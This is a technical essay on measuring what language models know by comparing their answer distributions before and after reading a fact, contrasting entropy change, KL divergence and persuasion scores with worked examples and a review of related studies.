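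Pezeshkpour compared prompting with fine-tuning on BERT and T5, another gap-filling model, using 100 facts for each relation in the LAMA test. The scores from the two methods correlated strongly, and more so in T5. Most of the mismatches involved facts whose answer was a location or a language. For the entropy change, a mismatch meant that one method raised the entropy and the other lowered it. Pezeshkpour concluded that prompting cannot replace fine-tuning for these relations, but did not identify the cause.

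### Models that return only their top tokens

When an interface returns only the most likely tokens, Pezeshkpour's approximation lists every token that appears in the top results before or after instillation, and adds one entry for everything else. It then spreads the missing probability evenly over the entries the interface did not return.

For example, suppose an interface returns two tokens each time. Before instillation they are Sydney (0.50) and Canberra (0.30), and afterwards Canberra (0.90) and Melbourne (0.04). The approximation fills in the rest as follows:

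| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.03 |

These figures give an entropy change of 0.734 and a KL divergence of 1.289. But the 0.03 for Sydney is a guess. If its real probability after instillation were 0.0001, the entropy change would rise only to 0.775, while the KL divergence would be 4.07. The approximation can badly understate the divergence when the fact has almost eliminated the model's earlier answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) uses a safer method when only the top 100 tokens are available. It puts all the remaining probability into a single entry, so the computed divergence is never higher than the real one.

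### A test with manufactured knowledge

Nobody has an independent measure of how well a model knows a fact, so Pezeshkpour tried to create facts that a model knew to different degrees. He took facts that BERT and T5 ranked poorly, and so presumably lacked, and fine-tuned the models on sentences that contained less and less information. The paper's examples are "John is married to Niki", "Mark married to Emma", "Liam to Ava", "William Sophia" and finally "Noah", which leaves out the spouse.

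After this training, the models had to complete the original, full sentences. A measure was right about a pair of facts if it indicated more knowledge of the one with the fuller training sentence. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Measure | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct answer | 51.6 | 30.9 |
| Entropy change | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| KL divergence | 74.5 | 67.8 |

Random choices would score about 50%. Both of Pezeshkpour's measures scored clearly higher than that, and higher than ranking. KL divergence beat entropy by only 2.3 and 1.4 points, and without margins of error the difference could be due to chance. Ranking in T5 scored well below 50%, which the paper does not explain. Ties may be the reason, since ranking cannot separate two facts that have the same rank.

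The test is limited because its "known" level describes the training sentence, not what the model learned from it. A model might learn that William and Sophia belong together just as well from two words as from a full sentence. The full training sentences also matched the test sentences exactly, so a good score could partly reflect familiarity with the wording. Facts learned in pretraining usually appear in many wordings.

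The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to read the probability of the correct answer before instillation. An experimenter who has the fact can do this with one measurement instead of two. This probability contains more information than the rank, so outperforming the rank does not show that measuring before and after is worth the extra work.

### Facts in generated paragraphs

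Pezeshkpour's other main test used facts that the models had not learned for the experiment. InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) and FLAN-T5 XL each wrote paragraphs about 500 popular people and things. A classifier checked 5,175 facts about these subjects against the paragraphs and labeled each one as correctly stated, omitted or hallucinated (stated incorrectly). If the scores measure knowledge, they should be higher for the hallucinated facts than for the correctly stated ones.

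The labels were imperfect, even though Pezeshkpour kept only those with a confidence above 0.95. Three people checked 100 examples of each class for each model. Their majority verdict agreed with the classifier on 100% of the correctly stated facts for InstructGPT and 92% for FLAN-T5, but on only 82% and 81% of the hallucinated ones, respectively. Such errors would hide part of any real difference between the classes.

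The paper reports an average score for each relation. Some of the results for InstructGPT are:

| Relation | KL, stated correctly | KL, hallucinated | Entropy change, stated correctly | Entropy change, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 1.999 | 0.584 | 0.336 | 0.429 |
| Position played (sport) | 1.410 | 0.136 | 0.271 | 0.399 |
| Place of birth | 1.335 | 2.501 | 0.192 | 0.346 |
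| Place of death | 0.461 | 0.135 | 0.206 | 0.159 |

The two scores lead to opposite conclusions for country of citizenship. InstructGPT knew the hallucinated facts much better than the ones it stated correctly according to KL divergence, but slightly less well according to entropy change.

Such conflicts are common in the full results, which give averages for both classes on 20 relations for InstructGPT and 17 for FLAN-T5. The two scores disagree in 13 of these 37 cases. For InstructGPT, the hallucinated facts have the higher average in 9 relations by KL divergence and in 14 by entropy change. For FLAN-T5, they have the higher average in 10 by KL divergence and in 6 by entropy change. Hallucinated facts are expected to score higher, but over both models they do so in 19 cases by KL divergence and 20 by entropy change, which is about what chance would give.

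These counts are a crude summary, because each average may cover many facts or only a few, and one large KL value can dominate it. A proper test would rank individual facts and report an AUROC, which the paper does not do. Pezeshkpour reads the results more favourably, emphasising the relations where the averages differ clearly and noting that most of the failures have a location or a language as the answer. For locations, the KL scores suggest that the models knew more about the facts they hallucinated than about those they stated correctly.

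Part of the problem may be that explicit instillation did not always work. Pezeshkpour looked at cases where the correct answer was still outside the top five predictions afterward. In both models, about 80% of these cases involved locations or languages. When instillation fails, a small change in the distribution does not show whether the model already knew the fact.

### How easily a prompt changes the answer

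In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) study how much a sentence in the prompt, true or false, changes a model's answer. They call this sentence the context and define two scores.

The persuasion score belongs to one context and one question. It is the KL divergence of the answers with the context from the answers without it:

persuasion = Σ P(answer, given context and question) × log [P(answer, given context and question) / P(answer, given question)]

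This is the reverse of Pezeshkpour's direction. For the change from the loose distribution to the firm one, it gives 0.551 instead of 0.751.

The susceptibility score for a question about one entity, such as a person or a country, is the average persuasion score over all contexts. It equals the mutual information between context and answer, provided that the answers "without the context" are the average over all contexts, as Du and colleagues define them, rather than the model's answers to the bare question. If one context names Canberra as the capital and an equally likely one names Sydney, a model that always answers with the city named in the context has a susceptibility of 0.693, as in the coin-toss example. A model that gives the same answers after both contexts has a susceptibility of zero.

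Du and colleagues expected models to be less susceptible on entities familiar from training. They took 122 relations, such as capital and official language, from the database YAGO. For each relation, they used 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 invented, and wrote 600 contexts. Some contexts made a plain claim, some added a word such as "definitely", and some were negative. Each relation had two open questions and two closed (yes-or-no) ones. They tested six versions of Pythia, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. To save computation, they used only the distribution of the next token.

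In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of 122 open queries and 61 of 122 closed ones. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. The researchers also counted, in about a third of the training text, how often each entity appeared near its correct answer. The correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23. Familiarity therefore lowers susceptibility, as expected, but too weakly to show whether a model knows a particular fact.

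The choice of contexts may help explain this. Each entity appeared in only 6 of the 600 contexts, so 99% of the weight in its susceptibility score comes from sentences about something else. A question about the capital of Slovenia would mostly be asked after claims about the capitals of other countries, some of them invented, so the score largely measures how much unrelated sentences change the answer. Contexts that mentioned the entity had significantly higher persuasion scores than those that didn't on 95–100% of open queries and 83–100% of closed ones, depending on the model.

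The persuasion score is also an inconsistent measure of persuasion. Contexts that got the 6.9-billion-parameter model to repeat their answer had significantly higher scores than contexts that didn't on 59% of open queries, but only 34% of closed ones. For open queries, the scores also varied noticeably with the wording. Pezeshkpour had hoped that subtracting one entropy from another would make results less sensitive to wording, but these results suggest that a before-and-after comparison does not remove that sensitivity.

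#### Comparing meanings instead of first tokens

A comparison of only the next token can miss a change between two answers that begin the same way, such as "New York" and "New Delhi". Comparing whole answers requires sampling, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), which cites both Pezeshkpour and Du's group, proposes more accurate ways to do this.

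*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers with and without the context and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It averages the token probabilities within each group, then computes the KL divergence between every group from one prompt and every group from the other. The mean of these divergences is the coherent persuasion score. This score can be above zero even when the context changes nothing. If a model answers both "Canberra" and "Sydney" under each prompt, the mean includes the divergence between the Canberra group and the Sydney group. A simpler method is to pool the answers from both prompts, group them once, and compare how often each meaning occurs with and without the context. The Jensen–Shannon divergence suits this comparison better than KL, because some meanings will have a count of zero.

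Marjanović and colleagues applied their score to three models with about 7 billion parameters, comparing facts that never change with facts that change over time or are in dispute. Contexts were most persuasive for facts that never or rarely change, even though the researchers had expected changeable facts to leave several competing answers in the model's weights. Semantic entropy alone did not predict how far a context would shift the answer, so high entropy before instillation does not guarantee a large change afterwards.

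### Adding a direction

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether the answer improved. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) show this on 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim about the answer, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. When the claim was correct, models with a larger average divergence gained more confidence in the right answer, with a correlation of at least 0.95 in magnitude. When the claim was false, models with a larger divergence lost more confidence in the right answer, with a correlation of about 0.98 on commonsense questions but only about 0.48 on arithmetic problems. These correlations are across models, so they do not show that KL divergence can identify which questions a given model knows.

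The targeted persuasion score adds a direction. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, base it on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability from one answer to another costs the amount moved times a price that the experimenter sets for that pair of answers. The experimenter also chooses a target distribution, usually with all the probability on one answer. The score is then:

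targeted persuasion = distance from target before the context − distance from target after it

The basic version gives all probability moved onto the target a weight of 1, so the score is the target's probability after the context minus its probability before. For the change from the loose distribution to the firm one, the score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 if the target is Canberra and 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25 if it is Sydney. The KL divergence is the same in both cases.

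The score can also give credit for partly right answers by measuring how far each answer is from the target. If a model rates a film from 0 to 9, the distance between two ratings can be their difference divided by 9. Suppose the target is 9 and a review moves the model from being certain of 3 to being certain of 7. The distance to the target falls from 6/9 to 2/9, so the score is 4/9, or about 0.44, whereas the basic version gives zero because the probability of 9 has not changed. For words, the distance can be based on a second model's estimate of how similar they are in meaning.

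Nguyen and colleagues tested the basic version on Qwen-2.5 7B with 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false claim, such as that Brazil's official language is French. The score was generally higher when the model switched to the false answer. It was sometimes high even when the top answer stayed the same, so it can detect changes that don't appear in the output. In another experiment, a model read nine positive film reviews and one negative one. The negative review affected the targeted score more when it came first or last than when it was in the middle, but the model's ratings did not show this difference.

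The targeted score is most useful as a measure of knowledge when the target is the correct answer. A positive score then shows how far the fact moved the model towards that answer. A score of zero is still ambiguous. The experimenter also has to list the possible answers in advance, and the experiments used only the next token.

### When the model ignores the prompt, or believes anything

A model that ignores the prompt shows no change, just like a model that already knew the fact. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.90 and none of its probabilities change after it reads that Canberra is the capital, the entropy change, the KL divergence and the targeted persuasion score are all zero. Du and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they found that emphatic contexts had the most effect on medium-sized models. They suggested that small models may be bad at using the context, while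 large ones may have stronger knowledge of their own. Either would lower the persuasion score.

Recent chatbots more often have the opposite problem. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions, each after a false statement about the answer. The questions concerned subjects of different popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. In a second version, the conversation first contained the model's own answer, and the user then presented the false statement as a new source that disagreed. The models adopted the false answer in these percentages of cases:

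| Model | Statement alone, obscure subjects | Statement alone, popular subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

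When given only the statement, as in explicit instillation, four of the five models accepted almost anything, however popular the subject. Popularity mattered more when the conversation included the model's own answer, though it hardly mattered for Gemini.

Instructions had an even larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. All five models adopted the false answer every time under the first instruction, but only between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time under the second. The weights did not change, so a before-and-after score can change greatly without any change in what the model knows. Experimenters should report the exact prompt and compare scores only when the instructions are the same.

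A model that adopts a false statement may still be able to give the correct answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) stopped conversations when a model first accepted a false answer, then continued each one in several ways. In one set of tests, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full conversation in context, and 42 of 46 with a neutral history in its place. Dutta and colleagues argue that a single susceptibility score does not distinguish a lasting error from one that disappears when the conversation is removed.

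#### Why a false statement does not reveal knowledge

Pham and Tran tested directly whether the divergence after a false statement depends on what the model knew. They gave models questions along with supporting facts from a database, but replaced the facts that led to the answer with false ones. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distributions with and without these facts, at the first token of the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on the others, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.022 to 0.037. For Qwen3.5-35B, both averages were 0.169.

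This result makes sense if the models mostly repeat the stated answer, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence then depends only on how likely that answer was beforehand. Suppose one model first gave Canberra a probability of 0.90, another gave Sydney 0.90, and both gave Melbourne 0.05. If a false statement names Melbourne as Australia's capital and both models repeat it, their divergences are equal, although only the first model had favored the correct answer. A true statement is more informative, because the divergence then depends on how likely the correct answer was.

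The distinction matters for systems that use such scores while generating text. *CoCoA* (2025) combines the entropy change with Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL divergence, to detect conflicts between a document and the model's own knowledge. AdaCAD gives a document more influence when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is larger, but a large divergence can show only that the document and the model disagree, not which one is right. In 267 cases where Llama knew the answer but the document was wrong, Pham and Tran found that the model answered wrongly 20% of the time without AdaCAD and 70% of the time with it.

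#### Checks for an ignored prompt

The simplest check is the probability of the stated answer after instillation. If that probability is still low, the model has not used the fact, and the experimenter should discard the case instead of counting it as knowledge. If the probability is high both before and after, the model was already giving the right answer, and it doesn't matter whether it also used the prompt.

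This check works for single questions, but a study also needs to show that its prompts work in general. The experimenter can test this by making the same kind of statement about an invented country, whose capital no model could have learned. If the answer doesn't move to the stated capital, the wording or the model is unsuitable for explicit instillation. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes another design, in which two prompts contain the same statement and question, but one tells the model to follow the statement and the other tells it to use its own knowledge. If both prompts get the same answer even when the statement is false, the model is probably not responding to the instruction.

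Extra text can also change an answer without supplying relevant information. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study of six models in which an added passage made them abandon the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models that judge other models' output. The judges kept most of their verdicts when given new context, and relevant and irrelevant context had similar effects on the rest. A before-and-after study should therefore include a sentence of the same form about a different subject. If "The capital of Austria is Vienna" changes the answer about Australia as much as the correct fact does, the score measures the effect of added text.

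## When the change in entropy and the KL divergence agree

Pezeshkpour's two scores gave opposite results in 13 of 37 comparisons between correctly stated and hallucinated facts. Labelling errors and small samples may explain some of these conflicts, but some would remain even with exact probabilities. The entropy change and the KL divergence are equal only under conditions that seldom hold for a language model.

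### The term that separates them

As before, P is the answer distribution before the model reads a fact, and Q is the distribution afterwards. The relation is simplest for KL(Q‖P), the direction that Du and colleagues use in their persuasion score. By definition,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q log(Q/P) = Σ Q log(1/P) − Σ Q log(1/Q)

The last sum is H(Q). Adding H(P) and then subtracting it again, written as Σ P log(1/P), gives

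KL(Q‖P) = [H(P) − H(Q)] + Σ (Q − P) log(1/P)

The bracket is the entropy change. In the other term, log(1/P) is the surprisal of each answer before the model read the fact. This surprise term takes the average of that surprisal under the new probabilities and subtracts its average under the old ones, so it measures how much more surprising the new answers would be to someone who still held the old probabilities. It is positive when probability moves to answers the model had considered unlikely, and negative when it moves to answers the model already favoured. *Time-adaptive phase estimation* (2024), a physics paper on choosing measurements, derives an equivalent formula.

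When the loose distribution for Australia's capital becomes the firm one, half of the probability moves from Sydney and Melbourne (surprisal 1.204 each) to Canberra (0.916). The surprise term is 0.5 × (0.916 − 1.204) = −0.144. Adding it to the entropy change of 0.695 gives 0.551, the KL divergence computed earlier.

The same arithmetic limits how far apart the two scores can be. The size of the surprise term is at most the amount of probability that moves times the difference in surprisal between the least and most likely answers. The scores will therefore be close if the model starts with only a slight preference. If it starts with 0.97 on one answer and 0.01 on another, their surprisals differ by 4.575 nats, so moving even a little probability can separate the scores.

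### Two conditions for exact agreement

#### A uniform starting point

If P is uniform over n answers, every answer has the same surprisal, log n. The surprise term becomes log n × Σ (Q − P), which is zero because Q and P both sum to 1. Both scores then equal log n − H(Q), whatever Q is.

The change in entropy and the KL divergence can agree when the model gives equal probability to each option in a short list. They can't realistically agree over tokens, because after any sensible question a model gives negligible probability to nearly all of the 50,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary.

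#### An average over contexts

The second condition makes the two measures agree on average over a set of contexts. Suppose context c occurs with probability p(c) and leads to the answer distribution Q_c. If P is the mixture Σ p(c) Q_c, then Q_c − P averages to zero for every answer, so the surprise terms cancel. The average entropy change and the average KL divergence then both equal the mutual information between context and answer. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) describes them as two points of view that agree in expectation.

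The scores for a single context can still differ. Suppose one context produces the firm distribution, an equally likely one produces the loose distribution, and P is their midpoint:

| Context leads to | Entropy change | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm distribution | 0.496 | 0.168 |
| Loose distribution | −0.199 | 0.129 |
| Average | 0.148 | 0.148 |

The rule holds for averages, but not for every update. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), which treats inductive reasoning as probability theory, states that every act of learning reduces entropy by exactly the KL divergence. The loose distribution in the table is a counterexample, because its entropy is higher than the midpoint's.

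#### Why a real model need not meet the second condition

A model computes one distribution for the question alone and a separate one for each context followed by the question. The calculation does not require the first to be the average of the others. The experimenter also chooses the contexts and how often each appears, and those frequencies need not match anything the model learned in training.

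The equality holds for Du and colleagues because they use the mixture, M, as P. If an experimenter uses the answers to the bare question instead, the averages become:

average KL(Q‖P) = mutual information + KL(M‖P)

average entropy change = mutual information + H(P) − H(M)

The average KL divergence is never lower than the mutual information, while the average entropy change can be higher or lower. In the earlier example of a model that repeats whichever city the context names, Canberra or Sydney, the mutual information was 0.693. If that model's answers to the bare question follow the firm distribution, the average entropy change is 0.394 and the average KL divergence is 1.551.

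This matters for proposals to treat a prompt as an experiment. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) measure the uncertainty that a context could remove as the entropy of the model's answers minus their average entropy once the context is in the prompt. They identify this difference with mutual information, which is correct only if the distribution of answers without the context is the mixture of the distributions with each possible context. One method they review comes close to meeting this condition. The model generates several possible clarifications of an ambiguous question and answers the question under each one, and the results are averaged. They report that this works better than using the model's answers to the question with no clarification.

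Using the mixture as the starting point makes each context's score depend on the other contexts. *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models* (Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in measurements of nerve cells. It requires that the score for one stimulus stay the same when the cell's response to very different stimuli changes, and none of the earlier methods it examines for dividing mutual information among stimuli meets this requirement. In the table above, the context that leads to the firm distribution has a KL divergence of 0.168. If the other context also led to the firm distribution, the mixture would be that same distribution and the score would fall to zero, although the first context would still produce the same answers. For a study of what a model knows, the bare question is usually the better starting point, even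 though the two scores then no longer have to agree on average.

### Four worked cases

The following cases use four possible answers, in the order Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. All scores are in nats.

| Case | P (before) | Q (after) | Entropy change | Surprise term | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, then right | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.219 | 0 | 1.219 |
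| Wrong, then right | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 4.392 | 4.392 |
| No change | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm, then unsure | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | −1.026 | 2.608 | 1.582 |

The undecided model starts from a uniform distribution, so the two scores are equal. Its entropy falls from ln 4 = 1.386 to 0.168.

The model that switches from Sydney to Canberra assigns the same four probabilities to different cities, so its entropy change is zero, the same as for the model that did not change. The KL divergence is zero for the unchanged model but 4.392 for the one that switches. The switch moves 0.96 of the probability from an answer with a surprisal of 0.030 to one with a surprisal of 4.605, a difference of 4.575, and 0.96 × 4.575 = 4.392.

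In the last case, the model becomes less certain, perhaps after reading a passage about the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne. The entropy change, measured as entropy before minus entropy after, is then negative. KL divergence can't be negative. The logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, so Σ Q log(P/Q) is at most Σ Q (P/Q − 1), which is at most zero. KL(Q‖P) is the negative of the first sum, so it is at least zero.

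Neither score measures whether the answer improved. If the first answer in the "firm, then unsure" case were Sydney and the second Canberra, both scores would be the same, but reading the fact would have raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.40.

A small KL divergence is stronger evidence of stability than a small entropy change. By Pinsker's inequality, the amount of probability that moves is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence is 0.01, at most about 7% of the probability moved. An entropy change of 0.01 sets no such limit, as the switch from Sydney to Canberra shows.

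### Changes of wording

KL divergence responds to any movement of probability, so it also increases when a model only rephrases its answer. Suppose the strings "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Sydney" have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 before the model reads a fact, and 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 afterwards. The entropy change is zero and the KL divergence is 2.457. The divergence would be just as large if the model had replaced one city with another, but the model still names Canberra 95% of the time.

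Grouping the strings by meaning solves this problem. Canberra then has 0.95 before and after, Sydney has 0.05, and the KL divergence is zero. In general, the divergence over strings splits into two parts:

KL over strings = KL over meanings + average KL between the wordings within each meaning

The average in the last part weights each meaning by its probability in Q. Neither part can be negative, so grouping strings by meaning never increases the divergence. It removes exactly the divergence due to shifts in probability between wordings of the same meaning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that their framework works with meanings as well as strings.

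Entropy change can also reflect wording. If a model initially divides its probability equally between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", and then always copies "Canberra" from the prompt, the entropy change and the KL divergence over strings are both 0.693. They agree because the initial distribution P is uniform, but the model's answer has not changed. Strings with the same meaning therefore still need to be grouped, even when the two scores agree.

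Grouping is more important for some prompts than others. Du and colleagues say their scores for open questions vary because different wordings lead to different kinds of answers. "The capital of Slovenia is" can continue in more ways than a question followed by "A:", and the next word might be "located", which isn't an answer. If an experimenter has only next-token probabilities, it helps to keep only the tokens that begin a possible answer, add up the probabilities of tokens that begin the same answer, and report the total probability of the other tokens.

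### The direction of the divergence

The figures above are for KL(Q‖P), but Pezeshkpour uses KL(P‖Q). Swapping the letters in the identity gives

KL(P‖Q) = [H(Q) − H(P)] + Σ (P − Q) log(1/Q)

When Q is uniform, meaning the model ends up completely undecided, KL(P‖Q) equals the negative of the entropy change. Usually the model becomes more certain instead, and then there is no simple reason for Pezeshkpour's two scores to be equal.

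For the four cases, KL(P‖Q) is:

| Case | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided, then right | 1.219 | 2.075 |
| Wrong, then right | 4.392 | 4.392 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Firm, then unsure | 1.582 | 0.776 |

Switching the direction of the KL divergence can change the order of two cases as well as their values. KL(Q‖P) is larger for the model that becomes unsure than for the undecided one that learns the answer, while KL(P‖Q) is smaller. A study that ranks facts by how much information the model lacked could therefore reach different conclusions from the same probabilities, depending on which direction it uses.

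The two directions of KL divergence differ most when the model accepts the fact completely. If Q puts all its probability on the stated answer, KL(Q‖P) equals the surprisal that this answer had before, log(1/P). For the undecided model, it cannot exceed ln 4 = 1.386. KL(P‖Q) has no such limit, because it averages over the old answers, including those whose new probabilities are close to zero. If the three rejected cities fell to 0.0001 each instead of 0.01, KL(Q‖P) would rise from 1.219 to 1.383, while KL(P‖Q) would rise from 2.075 to 5.522. The increase in KL(P‖Q) mostly reflects how small the rejected probabilities have become, which has little to do with what the model knew beforehand. KL(Q‖P) is therefore the better measure of prior knowledge from a true statement when the experimenter can read the probabilities directly. If the probabilities are estimated from samples, an answer that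 appears only after instillation makes KL(Q‖P) infinite.

### What a surprising observation is worth

Statisticians have studied this question since the 1950s, with a person's beliefs in place of a model's answers. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Shannon's entropy to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. The measure compares the entropy of a researcher's beliefs before and after the result. Gureckis (2021), in *A Note About Negative Information*, explains that Lindley allowed the measure to be negative for a single result, because a surprising observation can leave someone less sure. Lindley also proved that the average over possible results is never negative, and that "any experiment is informative, on the average" provided that the probabilities of the results depend on the unknown quantity.

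The "firm, then unsure" case fits this theory exactly. A person who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, would move from (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) after seeing evidence that is 97 times as probable if the answer is Sydney as if it is Canberra, and four times as probable as if it is Melbourne or Perth. Under the original beliefs, the probability of seeing such evidence is at most 2.5%. If it is 2.5%, this evidence would raise the entropy by 1.026 nats, and the other 97.5% of the time the entropy would fall by 0.078 nats. The average reduction in entropy would be 0.975 × 0.078 − 0.025 × 1.026 = 0.050 nats, which equals the average KL divergence.

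The guarantee depends on using the person's own beliefs to predict the results. Gureckis describes simulations by Fred Callaway in which information gain was negative, even when averaged over real data. The starting beliefs were so far from the truth that every observation was a surprise. The same can happen with a language model on a set of questions where it is confidently wrong and the facts only make it less certain. The average reduction in entropy would then be negative even though every fact was new to the model.

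*Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (DeGroot, 1962) applied the approach to series of experiments, for example to reduce uncertainty to a fixed level with the fewest experiments on average. DeGroot returned to the negative values at a conference in 1984. *Changes in Utility as Information* argues that a result which spreads out someone's beliefs is as informative as one that concentrates them, because it suggests that the earlier beliefs may have centred on the wrong value. A measure of the information in one observation should therefore never be negative.

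DeGroot derives such a measure from decisions. A forecaster announces a probability for every answer and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The forecaster maximizes the expected score by announcing their actual beliefs. In the "firm, then unsure" case, the expected score is −0.1677 before the observation and −1.1935 after it, a drop of 1.026. But each expectation uses the beliefs held at the time. Under the new beliefs, the old forecast has an expected score of −2.7753. Judged by those beliefs, the observation therefore raises the expected score by 1.582, which is KL(Q‖P). The surprise term corrects for judging the old forecast by the old beliefs.

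Different rewards lead to different measures. If the forecaster must name one answer and receives 1 for being right, the value of an observation is the new probability of the new favourite minus the new probability of the old favourite. The value is 0.96 for the model that switches from Sydney to Canberra, and zero whenever the favourite stays the same. DeGroot concludes that choosing a measure of information means choosing a decision problem. This weakens any claim that KL divergence is the one correct measure, but gives a good reason to prefer it when the whole distribution matters.

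For similar reasons, philosophers disagree about how to interpret mutual information. In *Information and Inaccuracy*, Roche and Shogenji reject reading it as reduced uncertainty, because that conflicts with the assumption that more information puts us in a better position. They find that reading it as divergence avoids this conflict but depends too much on the choice of divergence measure, so they propose reduction in expected inaccuracy instead.

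### Adding up several observations

Entropy changes add up, which is a clear advantage. If a model moves from P to Q₁ after one statement and then to Q₂ after another, the two changes, H(P) − H(Q₁) and H(Q₁) − H(Q₂), sum to the total change, H(P) − H(Q₂).

KL divergence does not work this way. Suppose the undecided model first reads a false statement and gives Sydney 0.97, then reads a correction and gives Canberra 0.97:

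| Step | Entropy change | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided to Sydney | 1.219 | 1.219 |
| Sydney to Canberra | 0 | 4.392 |
| Sum of the steps | 1.219 | 5.611 |
| Directly from undecided to Canberra | 1.219 | 1.219 |

DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, considered this a serious flaw in the KL divergence, which researchers then commonly used for nerve cell responses. They proposed the entropy reduction instead and proved that it was the only measure that adds up over successive observations. Both measures average to the mutual information, as does any weighted average of the two, so that property alone isn't a reason to choose one over the other. Bezzi, in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, gives both formulas and cites DeWeese and Meister's proof that the KL divergence is the only one of these measures that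 is never negative.

Bezzi shows that KL divergence obeys the chain rule over several parts of a response to one stimulus, but not over several parts of the stimulus. For a language model, the stimulus is the context and the parts of the response are the tokens of the answer. The KL divergence of a whole answer is therefore the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the earlier tokens that the model produces after reading the context. The divergences do not add up across successive facts, because those are parts of the context.

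DeGroot offers two reasons not to abandon KL divergence over this. First, the steps add up on average under every measure in his framework, including KL divergence, when the observations occur as often as the original beliefs predict. Second, they add up even in a single case if we judge every step by the final beliefs, replacing Σ Q₁ log(Q₁/P) with Σ Q₂ log(Q₁/P) for the first step. In the example, the move to Sydney then counts as −3.173 and the correction as 4.392, which gives 1.219. The first value is negative because the first statement moved the model away from its final beliefs. However, the value of a step can then change each time the model reads something new.

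### Choosing between them

Entropy change is the right measure of whether a fact made the model more certain, and of the total effect of several facts in a row. KL(Q‖P) over answers grouped by meaning is better for testing whether the model already held the fact, because it detects a switch from one confident answer to another, which entropy change can miss. If the model had almost no preference among answers at the start, either measure works.

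In all other cases, it's worth reporting both measures, along with the direction of the divergence and the probability of the correct answer before and after. A large divergence with little entropy change suggests that the model switched from one confident answer to another, and a large divergence with a negative entropy change suggests that the fact made the model less certain. If both are near zero, the experimenter still has to check whether the model used the fact.

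## When low entropy means the model is close to the truth

Comparing a model's answers before and after it reads a fact takes two measurements and requires the experimenter to have the fact. Most uncertainty scores need neither, because they use only the entropy of the model's own answers. A low value is meant to indicate that the model is close to the truth. Let p be the model's distribution over possible answers, grouped by meaning, and let p* be the true distribution. Using entropy this way assumes that KL(p*‖p) is low when H(p) is low. This is usually true when a question has one correct answer, but when it has several, the relationship can disappear or even reverse.

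### The two parts of the loss

As before, the model's expected loss is the sum of an aleatoric part, H(p*), and an epistemic part, KL(p*‖p):

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The model's own entropy, H(p), does not appear in this equation. Entropy can therefore indicate what a model knows only under some further condition.

### When there is one correct answer

With one correct answer, H(p*) is zero and the divergence equals the loss:

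KL(p*‖p) = −log p(correct)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's entropy is 0.5 nats. The two probabilities must then be 0.80 and 0.20. The divergence is −ln 0.80 = 0.22 if the more likely answer is correct and −ln 0.20 = 1.61 if it is wrong. We can't tell from the entropy which answer is correct, but we know the divergence is at least 0.22.

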